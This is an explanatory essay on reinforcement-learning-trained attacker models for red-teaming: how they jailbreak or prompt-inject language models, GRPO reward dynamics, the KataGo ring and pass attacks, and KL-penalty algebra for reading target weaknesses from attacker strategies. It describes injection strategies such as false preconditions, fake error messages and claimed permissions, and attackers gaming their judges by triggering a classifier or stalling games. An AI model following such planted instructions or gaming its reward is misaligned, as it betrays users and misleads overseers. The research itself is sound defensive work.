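# What a trained attacker's strategies reveal about the weaknesses of the model it attacks

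## How attackers are trained and what they leave to read

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its faults before someone hostile does. Attacks on language models are usually text. People first wrote these attacks by hand, and many still do, but since 2022 researchers have also trained language models to write them. One model (the attacker) writes an input, another (the target) responds, and a judge, which may be a few lines of code or a third model, decides whether the target has failed. Over many rounds, the attacker succeeds more often and its attacks tend to become more similar.

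Most people who build an attacker want its attacks, either to test a product or to train the product's next version. But if training has pushed the attacker towards a few ways of making the target fail, we should also be able to learn something from them about where the target is weak, and perhaps why. How much we can learn depends a good deal on how the attacker is trained.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

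A jailbreak is a request phrased so that a model gives help it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in text the model reads, which the model follows against the wishes of its user or developer.

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction to an AI system placed in material from a third party, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. For example, the owner of a web page about bicycle repair might add a line telling any AI system to urge daily exercise. If a user asks an assistant to summarise the page and the summary ends by recommending a morning run, the injection has worked. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses this goal as an example, but a more harmful injection could tell the assistant to send the user's files to a stranger. In a direct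 injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the conversation to override the developer's rules, for example to make a shop's order-tracking assistant give fitness advice.

Direct injections and jailbreaks are easy to confuse. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how people construct prompt injections, distinguishes them by what the text overrides. An injection overrides an instruction from a developer or user, a jailbreak works against the model's safety training, and some attacks do both.

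### One round of training

With the bicycle page as the scenario, a round goes like this:

1. The training program draws a scenario: the user's request, the page the target will read, and the attacker's goal (a summary that urges exercise).
2. The attacker receives a description of the scenario and writes a passage to plant in the page.
3. The program inserts the passage, and the target answers the user's request as it would any other.
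4. The judge inspects the answer. Here it need only settle whether the text urges daily exercise.
5. The program turns the verdict into a number, the reward, which is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.
6. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights so that attacks like the successful ones become more probable.

None of this requires access to the target's internals, but it does require a judge to score the attacks, and the type of judge varies. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, built an attacker called RL-Hammer with goals such as unlocking the user's front door, and used string matching to check whether the target had called the right tool with the right parameters. Beutel and colleagues asked a language model a yes/no question and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement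 Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a system in which the scorer is a separate, replaceable service, so one target can have a fixed rule and another a small classifier. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, gave a low reward for output that contained no readable attack, a slightly higher one for a well-formed attack that failed, and a high one for an attack that succeeded.

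The attacker's policy is the probability distribution over attacks that it produces in a given situation, and its reference policy is the distribution it had before reinforcement learning. Training raises the policy's average reward. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the reward is 0 or 1, this average is the attack success rate on single attempts. (Other studies count the share of scenarios in which at least one of, say, ten attempts works.) Average reward gives no extra credit for finding a second weakness once the first one works.

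### GRPO

Many recent attackers learn by group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. An older method, PPO, trains an extra model to predict how much reward to expect, so that it can tell a good result from a merely usual one. GRPO drops the extra model. It draws a group of attacks for the same scenario, scores them all, and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

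advantage of an attack = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes an attack more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as the model's answers becoming more like those marked correct and less like the others.

If one attack in a group of eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces a single lucky success. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the attacker learns nothing. When each attack succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group of *K* attacks contains both successes and failures is 1 − (1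 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*. With *s* at 1% and *K* at 8, that is under 8%.

This is why training stalls against robust targets. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) also found that the attacker settles on the few attacks that happened to work, so its output narrows before it has found anything better. To counter this, *PISmith* adds a bonus for randomness while successes are scarce and gives each success extra weight. RL-Hammer trains against a weak and a strong target at once. *Climbing the Hill* trains against progressively stronger targets. Its small attacker never succeeded when trained directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, a frontier model from OpenAI, but after training against two weaker OpenAI models first, it broke Terra within ten attempts in 45.0% of test cases. These remedies make the resulting strategies harder to interpret, since an attacker trained against two other targets first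 may keep habits it learned from them.

The original GRPO also penalises the policy for drifting from the reference policy. Wen and colleagues removed that penalty because it slowed the attacker down. The attacks still stayed readable, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the attacker having started as an ordinary language model.

### From 2022 to the attackers of 2026

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, an early study of trained attackers, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for a chatbot and a classifier flag the offensive replies. They wanted readable, well-formed questions because earlier automated attacks on text models had mostly found arbitrary or unintelligible strings, which did little to explain where and why a model goes wrong. When they only prompted the attacking model, its questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Training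 it with reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but its questions narrowed towards a single pattern.

A prompted attacker is a language model instructed to attack. It may revise its attempts based on the target's replies, but its weights stay fixed, so it draws only on its general knowledge and the conversation so far. A trained attacker's weights are also shaped by the results of thousands of attempts on the particular target it attacks, which is why trained attackers are worth studying. Wen and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model had no success against GPT-4o when prompted, but a 98% success rate after training. Training does not guarantee the strongest attack, however. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark, has its own attack method, which beat RL-Hammer and PISmith on eight defences even after both had trained on their full published schedules.

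*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses token-level optimisation. It appends a string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to a harmful request and improves the string by substitution. At each step, the method uses the target's gradients to find single-token swaps that look likely to raise the probability of an agreeable opening, tries a random sample of them, and keeps the best. This requires access to the target's weights, and the resulting string often looks like noise. It proves that a weakness exists but gives a reader little idea of what the weakness is. *Learning to Inject* (2026) is an intermediate case. It uses GRPO to train a policy that writes suffixes, one pairing of goal and user task at a time.

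Beutel and colleagues tried to make trained attackers produce more varied attacks, using two steps. First, a language model generates a large and varied list of goals, each with its own yes/no criterion for the judge. Then an attacker trains on those goals, with an example attack for each that it should not stray too far from. Varied goals were not enough, because attacks on quite different topics still followed one pattern, such as asking for a satirical newspaper column. So they let the attacker make several attempts in a row and rewarded each for differing in style from the ones before. To measure style, they took each attack's embedding (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another) and subtracted the part that lay along the directions the goals span. What remains should reflect style more than topic. They multiplied the rewards for success, closeness to the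 example, novelty of style and brevity, so that an attack could not make up for failing at one by excelling at another. They rewarded brevity because padding an attack with arbitrary text is an easy way to make it look original.

Their results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo show the trade-off:

| Attacker | Diversity of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Plain reinforcement learning, after Perez and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.96 |
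| Penalty for resembling earlier batches | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Separate criterion for each goal, single attempt | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| The same, several attempts | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| The same, with the reward for style | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The last column overstates the method's success because it counts any response that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. When Beutel and colleagues counted only responses in which the target did the specific thing the goal described, success fell to 15% for the single-attempt attacker and 3% for the attackers with several attempts, which had largely learned to trigger the classifier and ignore the goal. For indirect injections, they measured success only by the goal's own criterion, and the full method reached 35%, compared with 2% for prompting.

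By late 2025, trained attackers were in common use. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, gradient methods, search and human competitors to break twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports using a trained attacker on its own browser agent. In 2026 the company scaled up the approach with GPT-Red, which trains against targets that are also learning to resist. In *David vs. Goliath*, Kachman (2026) trained an attacker to talk a tool-using agent into forbidden actions and found that it settled on short, instruction-like phrasing rather than long persuasion. *Red-TTT* (2026) trains the attacker during the attack, updating its weights anew for each behaviour it tries to elicit.

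### Four things to read

An attacker leaves four kinds of material behind. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a target: its output only, its output with probabilities, or everything inside it. The same levels can describe access to an attacker.

- Its attacks. Output alone is enough, whether from running the attacker or from a log of its training.
- Its probabilities, meaning how likely the policy makes any given attack, including attacks it never happened to write. These require the weights or an interface that returns token probabilities, and a comparison with the reference policy requires the same for the starting model.
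- Its written reasoning. This exists only where the attacker reasons in text before it attacks, and is open only to those whom the operator allows to see it.
- Its weights, and its activations, which are the internal numerical states that arise while it writes. These require full access.

In practice, a company can study its own attacker more closely than outsiders can. OpenAI has released neither GPT-Red nor the details of its training, so outsiders have only the examples it published. RL-Hammer and PISmith start from small open-weight models and come with code, so a researcher who repeats the training can study the attacks, the probabilities and the internals. Red-TTT has no single attacker to examine, because it produces a separate set of weights for each behaviour. In every case, checking that an attack works still requires access to the target.

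### Strategies and failure structure

A strategy is a family of attacks thought to succeed for the same reason, whatever their wording. For example, two passages could be planted in the bicycle page. One uses legal language to make a health notice a condition of the site's licence for any summary. The other is a fake error message stating that summaries are locked until a wellbeing check is complete. The wording is almost entirely different, but both passages present the attacker's task as something the target must do before it can do the user's task.

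Nasr and colleagues found an attack of this family that beat a defence called prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the target focused on it. In their account, the attack worked because the defence only emphasises the user's task. An attack presented as a step towards that task can still work, or even work better, when the task is emphasised.

Damianakis and Psounis similarly separate an injection's request (what it asks for) and delivery (how it reaches the target) from its construction. They observe that an attacker can change the topic, channel and much of the wording while the construction stays the same. Construction is a property of the text, whereas a strategy includes a guess about the target. Counting attacks is no substitute for identifying their constructions or strategies. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same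 prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that a larger set of attacks may be one attack repeated, and that training agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack.

The failure structure of a target is the set of its distinct weaknesses, with the cause of each and the conditions under which it appears. One entry for the sandwiched target might be that it accepts a claimed precondition as part of the user's task, along with the kinds of document and request for which it does so. This is much more than a list of successful attacks. *REPRO* (2026), which searches for attacks with an optimiser, ranks the five most successful strategies against each of eleven model families. It calls these rankings vulnerability profiles but makes no claim about causes.

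*Heads of Security* (2026) prints attacks from two RL-Hammer attackers, each trained against a different defence. One attacker's injections are long and keep restating the requested action. The other's are short and assert that the necessary permissions are already in place. The printed examples do not show which of these features, if any, determines whether an attack succeeds.

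## The argument from strategy to weakness, tested on the game of Go

Suppose an attacker trained on the bicycle page ends up presenting nearly every injection as something the target must do before it can summarise. The target may well be weak to claimed preconditions, but that conclusion rests on five premises, any of which could be false.

1. *The reward records real failures of the target.* It failed for Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak attackers, which learned to set off the classifier and ignore the goal.
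2. *The strategy is frequent because training rewarded it, not because the attacker favoured it beforehand.* Suppose fake error messages and legal notices work equally well, but the untrained attacker writes ninety error messages for every legal notice. Error messages will supply nearly all the early successes, and training may drive out the legal notices although the target is just as weak to them.
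3. *The attacks grouped under the strategy succeed for one reason.* Two injections may both pose as error messages. One might work because the target defers to anything that looks like a system fault, the other only because it stands at the very end of the page, where any instruction would have worked.
4. *That reason lies in the target.* In a cooperative game, an attacker rewarded for its partner's low score can simply stop playing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes attackers that collected no coins and so reduced every partner's reward to zero, which reveals nothing about the partners. A method that ruled out such sabotage did find a weakness, in a cooking game: one partner always moved as if the two players would pass each other clockwise.
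5. *The weakness holds beyond the conditions of training.* *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared trained attackers under many training settings, picked out the strongest 5% of settings against each defence, and found little overlap between defences. An attacker tuned to one defence may do poorly against the next.

If the reward is sound and a strategy succeeds because of something in the target, the strategy has exposed a weakness, however it became frequent. Premise 2 is needed to draw conclusions from the strategy's frequency, for example that this is the target's main weakness, or that strategies missing from the attacker's output would have failed.

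The fullest test of the argument comes from a board game.

### KataGo and its attackers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A group with no liberties left comes off the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

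Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined. KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is stronger than any human beyond about 128 visits per move.

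The attackers learned in much the same way as KataGo, with three differences:

- An attacker played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to query the network on any position, but not access to its weights.
- It started from random weights, in a network of about a million parameters against KataGo's 47 million. Since such a beginner would lose every game, it met early versions of KataGo first, then later ones, and finally the latest version with more and more search.

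The judge was the score at the end of the game.

### Winning by a pass

The first attacker claims one corner and leaves a few stones scattered across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. When KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, which ends the game. The attacker wins because the scoring rules give no points for territory that still has enemy stones in it. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

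Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting, so a human might well pass there too. Some people therefore suspected that KataGo had merely learned, or been set, to behave like a human. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional human-like features and that it lost under the rules it had trained on. Its estimates just before the pass that lost the game were also badly wrong. It put its chance of winning above 99.5% and its expected lead at about 134 points, but it lost by 86.

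To check that passing caused the defeats, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,600 test games. Even without this patch, KataGo was vulnerable only when it used little or no search. With 8 visits of search, it lost 15% of games to the original attacker and 88% to an attacker that also simulated the search. With 32 visits, it stopped losing.

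The patch introduced a new weakness. Some Go positions contain a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should pass. One attacker, which started from an early version of KataGo instead of random weights, learned to steer games into such standoffs, where the patched program had to move and lost its stones. The same attacker lost to unpatched KataGo, so the weakness came from the patch, but anyone who read the attacker's games without knowing about the patch would have blamed the network.

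### Winning with a ring

Wang and colleagues also trained an attacker from random weights against the patched program, and it learned a quite different strategy. The attacker places a small group that looks dead in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds that group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or more, the attacker slowly encloses the ring from outside. For most of that time KataGo could save its stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere and the attacker captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

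This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when the program searched with 4,096 visits per move. Removing the patch made little difference (the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games). The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when the program used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

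The attacker that beat KataGo is a poor Go player. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about novice level, and a novice co-author of the paper beat it. Since beginners can beat it, it did not beat KataGo by playing better Go.

A Go expert on the team read sampled games from every stage of training. The early wins, mostly against a weak early version of KataGo, followed no pattern a human could recognise. After about 220 million training steps, the attacker began luring its opponent into building one large group with few liberties, surrounded by stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. That group was only sometimes a ring, and the attack almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, rings became the main pattern. Towards the end, the attacker increasingly used rings in which the decisive mistake comes several moves before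 the capture, and it started to beat KataGo playing with a lot of search only at that stage.

### From the attacker to a human player

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the study, learned the ring strategy from the attacker's game records. Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games on the same public server against a KataGo-based program run by other people, the strongest available there at the time. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that Pelrine had no computer help during the games. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. For comparison, Lantz's *Go Lives* describes a match in which the top human player, Shin Jinseo, received two stones from KataGo, lost the first game and won the next two.

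During play, Pelrine had no access to KataGo's network and no tree search. He used the attacker's general plan, which was to get the program to surround a group, surround the program's encircling stones in turn, and make their capture certain before the program defended. Since that plan was enough to win, the exact placement of the attacker's stones cannot have been essential.

The strategy also transferred to other programs better than the attacker did. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It was at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. Human players using the ring strategy have beaten both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. A trained attacker can therefore win few games against a new target that fully shares the original target's weakness.

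### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began using hand-picked ring positions to start 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023, the original attacker no longer won when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. They expected Go to be an easy place to build a robust system because an attacker has few legal moves to choose from, the programs play far better than people, and the game is already adversarial.

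The first was Wu's program, after a further seven to twelve months of training on ring positions. In the second, the target and attacker took turns training for nine rounds. The target played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that attacker. Then the attacker trained until it won again or used up its training budget. For the third, Tseng and colleagues built a new Go program on a vision transformer, to test whether the weakness came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs use.

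The table combines the results of Wang and colleagues (the first two rows) with those of Tseng and colleagues.

| Target | Attacker's starting point | Strategy | Attacker's win rate (target's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Random weights | Ring | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original ring attacker | Ring | 47% (4,096); 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attacker from the row above | Ring with a nearly constant inner shape | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
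| KataGo, December 2023 | Early version, before rings | "Gift" of two stones | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attacker of May 2023 | Large, oblong ring | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring attacker of the previous round | Ring around a very small group | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Early version, before rings | Ring, with many attacking stones open to capture | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
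| KataGo after nine rounds | Original ring attacker | Ring, after passing for the first few moves | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) |
| Transformer program | Original ring attacker | Ring in the centre of the board | 78% (65,536) |

Every repair worked against the attacks it was built to stop. When Wu added positions from the two attackers of December 2023 to KataGo's training, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero. A new attacker then beat the retrained KataGo. The repairs did increase the computing power needed for an attack, and over the nine rounds the attackers used 18 times as much as the defence. But the strongest attacker against the final target still needed only 26% of the total computing power that went into that target.

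The gift attack is the only strategy in the table without a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. A dead group of the attacker's comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo. This weakness is surprising because KataGo trained under that rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule makes illegal.

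Pelrine tried to reproduce the new attacks by hand. He won with the oblong ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits, and also beat the transformer program with a ring. The gift attack worked only against KataGo with a single visit and failed at 256 and 512. The ring with the constant inner shape took him more than twenty attempts, and he finally won through a move that made two threats at once, which the attacker does not seem to use. So a human win with what looks like the same strategy does not prove that the human understands why the attacker wins.

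### Looking for the cause

In a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu, KataGo's developer, described how a network might count the liberties of a group. The network would pass a running total from each stone to the next, adding each stone's own liberties along the way. This total is correct if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, according to Wu's hypothesis as Wang and colleagues report it, the count can go round and add the same liberties again, so a ring looks very safe however few liberties it has.

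Wang and colleagues looked for signs of such an error inside the network by comparing its activations on pairs of positions. The positions in each pair differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other, while the score, the best move and the safety of every group stayed almost the same. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each a map of the board) differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels also differed between KataGo before and after the first repair on a single ring position. When the ring was already broken in both positions, the channels showed nothing unusual.

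That links the channels to rings fairly convincingly, but it does not show that they cause KataGo's misjudgement. Wang and colleagues did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement recovered, and they note that the fault may begin in an earlier layer. No later study seems to have looked for the cause inside KataGo, and researchers have instead tried other kinds of network.

Wu suggested that convolution, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, might lead a network to judge groups locally, in a way that fails on large ones. The transformer program is evidence against this, because it lost to a retrained ring attacker and also misjudged a ring on a board of only 11×11. It gave White a 79.9% chance of winning in a position that was won for Black, and 1.7% after Tseng and colleagues changed a single stone to break the ring. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer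 in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of the two designs against the original ring attacker and describes it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

The remaining explanation is the way these programs learn. *Beyond the Board*, a post by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work, suggests that self-play or the strategic dynamics of Go itself may be responsible. Rings are rare in normal play, and a program that plays only against itself may never learn to punish the mistakes it makes with them. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a strong program another way and then attacking that program.

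### How the premises fare

The reward was about as sound as a reward can be, but it still had to be monitored. While training the gift attacker, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was prolonging games to the 900-move limit, where the program scored the board as it stood. A position can be winning if scored early but losing if played to the end, so the attacker may have been getting credit for games it would have lost. They began to count such games as losses, and the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. A heavier penalty reduced it to zero.

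There is good evidence that reward made the ring strategy frequent in the original attacker. Random weights have no bias toward rings, and the strategy emerged late, after others had failed against stronger opponents. The later attackers are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Most of them started from an attacker that already made rings, so they may have inherited the strategy. Only two started from a version that did not yet rely on rings. One of these also developed a ring attack, and the other found the gift attack. Counting only independent discoveries therefore gives two of the ring attack, including the original, and one of the gift attack. Even the second ring attacker kept some behaviors of its starting version, and it stalled at 4,096 visits although a stronger ring attack existed.

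It is less clear whether all the ring attacks succeed for the same reason. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a reader asked whether the new attacks were fundamentally the same or exploited different faults. KataGo's developer replied that the attack on the transformer and the one that leaves many stones open to capture were both still ring attacks. A person who can defend against one ring attack can defend against them all, so to a human they are one family. But if they all exploited a single fault, a repair that removed it should have stopped every ring attack, and after nine rounds the target beat all eight earlier attackers but still lost to the ninth. KataGo may have several related faults where a person sees one, or the repairs may only have taught it to recognise particular rings, and win rates can't show which explanation is right.

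Similar-looking wins can also depend on different conditions. The attacker that passes for its first few moves won with both colours, but its wins as Black also relied on a setting that kept KataGo from passing. With that setting off, KataGo as White could have replied with a pass and won at once.

The evidence most strongly supports the claim that the attacker wins because of something in the target. The attacker loses to novices, the target's own estimates are very wrong, and changing one stone corrects them. But the target here includes the network's search, settings and patches as well as the network itself. The standoff attack exploited a patch, and the wins as Black partly exploited a setting.

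The ring weakness persisted under conditions outside training, including more search, other programs, a new architecture and several rounds of repair. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from lost games, it still chose a losing move every time. A little search was enough to stop the pass attack, however. The gift attacker won no games against the KataGo of June 2022, even at 4 visits, but Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions. The attacker apparently failed because it had become too specialised to bring those positions about.

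### What makes Go easier than language

Go's fixed rules determine exactly who wins. To decide whether an attack on a language model succeeded, someone usually has to build a judge, which will make mistakes. Go is also zero-sum, so an attacker gains nothing by making both players do worse.

In Go, the attacker's strategies are visible on the board and a player knows what the target should have done instead, so Pelrine could recognise a ring, describe it and try it out. A successful prompt injection against a language model may combine a false claim of authority, a particular layout and a repeated request, and there are no agreed terms for the part that made it succeed. Experiments are also easier to control in Go, because changing one stone can break a ring and leave the rest of the position almost unchanged. Changing one sentence of an injection alters its meaning, tone and length together,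 which makes it much harder to isolate a cause inside the model.

The attackers also start from different points. The one that discovered the ring started with random weights, so it had no initial bias toward any strategy. An attacker against a language model usually starts as a language model itself, with strong tendencies in how it phrases an instruction, an excuse or an official notice. Some of the strategies it settles on will come from those tendencies.

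## What an attacker's preferences do and do not measure

A trained attacker's output reflects both the tendencies of the language model it started from, called the reference policy, and the changes made by the reward. Algebra can separate the two if training penalises drift from the reference policy and runs until no further improvement is possible. Hardly any real attacker meets both conditions, but this ideal case shows which quantity to measure and how departing from each condition distorts it.

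### Reward minus a penalty

For a fixed scenario, such as the bicycle page, let *x* be an attack, π₀(*x*) the probability that the reference policy writes it, and π(*x*) the probability that the policy being trained writes it. Let *r*(*x*) be the attack's average reward, which is its success rate when rewards are 0 or 1.

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) over the attacks that the policy in training writes. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy comes to favour attacks that the old one rarely wrote. A positive number β sets the strength of the penalty, so training tries to maximise

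average of [*r*(*x*) − β · log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*))]

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper on training chatbots from human preferences, derive the best possible policy, a result they credit to earlier work:

π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the sum of π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) over all possible attacks. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

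We can prove this by writing *r*(*x*) as β · log exp(*r*(*x*)/β), which turns the bracket above into −β · log[π(*x*) / (π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β))]. By the definition of π\*, the denominator inside the logarithm is *Z* · π\*(*x*), so the bracket equals β · log *Z* − β · log(π(*x*)/π\*(*x*)). Its average is a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π\*.

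*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the same result in terms of expected payoffs, so it covers cases where the same attack succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

*r*(*x*) = β · log(π\*(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) + β · log *Z*

The last term is the same for every attack in the scenario, so differences in reward correspond to differences in the log ratio, log(π\*(*x*)/π₀(*x*)), which measures how much more or less often the attacker writes *x* than it did before training. If one attack has become five times as common and another half as common, the first works better, even if it is still the rarer of the two.

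### A worked example

Suppose an untrained attacker mostly writes blunt orders, sometimes polite requests, and rarely false preconditions (claims that the attacker's task must come first). The numbers below are invented. The lower rows give the shares the formula predicts for three penalty strengths, rounded to whole percentages.

| | Blunt orders | Polite requests | False preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
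| Success rate against the target | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Share before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Share after training, β = 0.2 | 47% | 35% | 17% |
| Share after training, β = 0.15 | 28% | 40% | 33% |
| Share after training, β = 0.1 | 5% | 29% | 65% |

As the penalty weakens, the attacker's most common strategy changes from blunt orders to polite requests to false preconditions, even though the target is the same in every row. At β = 0.2, someone who counted the attacks would conclude that blunt orders are the target's main weakness, although nine in ten of them fail.

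Multiplying the log ratios by β gives the differences between the strategies' success rates at both values of β. At β = 0.2, the log ratios are −0.64 for blunt orders, 1.36 for polite requests and 2.86 for false preconditions. Multiplied by β, they become −0.13, 0.27 and 0.57. The gaps between these values are 0.40 and 0.30, which equal the differences between success rates of 10%, 50% and 80%. At β = 0.1, the log ratios are −2.82, 1.18 and 4.18, and multiplying by β gives the same gaps.

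### Limits of the log ratio

A researcher cannot recover the success rates from the log ratios alone. If each strategy succeeded ten percentage points less often against a second target (0%, 40% and 70%), training would produce exactly the same attacker. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding a fixed amount to every reward in a scenario leaves the best policy unchanged. To turn differences into success rates, a researcher has to measure at least one strategy's success rate directly. The constant also varies between scenarios, so a log ratio from the bicycle page is not comparable with one from an email.

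The value of β is also uncertain. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the balance between reward and penalty shifts as the attacker improves, and the β in a training configuration is not the β in the formula. The relative sizes of the gaps don't depend on β. In the example, the log ratios are 2.0 and 1.5 apart at β = 0.2, and 4.0 and 3.0 apart at β = 0.1, so the gaps are in a four-to-three proportion in both cases. Measuring two strategies directly would determine both the scale and the constant, and measuring a third could then test whether the formula describes the attacker.

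The formula applies to single attacks, but a strategy is a family of them, and the table assumes that every attack in a family works equally often. Suppose instead that half the polite requests always work and the other half never do. The family's average success rate is still 50%, but at β = 0.1 its log ratio would match that of a family whose attacks all work 93% of the time, because training so strongly multiplies the probability of the requests that work. So a strategy's log ratio depends more on its best wordings than on its typical ones.

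Mode collapse is a trained attacker's narrowing onto one or a few strategies. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that a penalty prevents it, because if the reference policy gives every option some probability, so does the penalised optimum. But this only guarantees that no share reaches exactly zero. At β = 0.05 in the example, false preconditions would make up 98% of attacks, and blunt orders about one in 14,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a weak penalty such as 0.001 leaves effectively a single solution. On this account, collapse can be the correct solution to the training problem, with no fault in the algorithm.

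When two attacks earn the same reward, their relative frequency stays the same as in the reference policy, however weak the penalty. The hypothetical attacker in the previous section writes ninety error messages for every legal notice, though both work equally well. At the optimum, it would keep that ratio. The log ratios of the two attacks would be equal, which correctly reflects that they work equally well, but anyone counting attacks would conclude that the target is much weaker to error messages.

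### Why real attackers depart from the formula

Many recent attackers, including RL-Hammer and those in *Heads of Security*, train without this penalty. For RL-Hammer, Wen and colleagues found that even a coefficient of 0.01 noticeably lowered the attacker's reward. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the most successful attacks. If several attacks are equally successful, any mixture of them is optimal, and which mixture appears depends on how training went.

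Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out that path for a simplified policy, which chooses directly among a few outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its average reward. For two outcomes with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the logarithm of *p*₁/*p*₂ changes at the rate

*p*₁ · *a*₁ − *p*₂ · *a*₂

where *a* is an outcome's advantage, here its reward minus the current average. An outcome that is already common therefore gets a larger push than a rare one with the same advantage.

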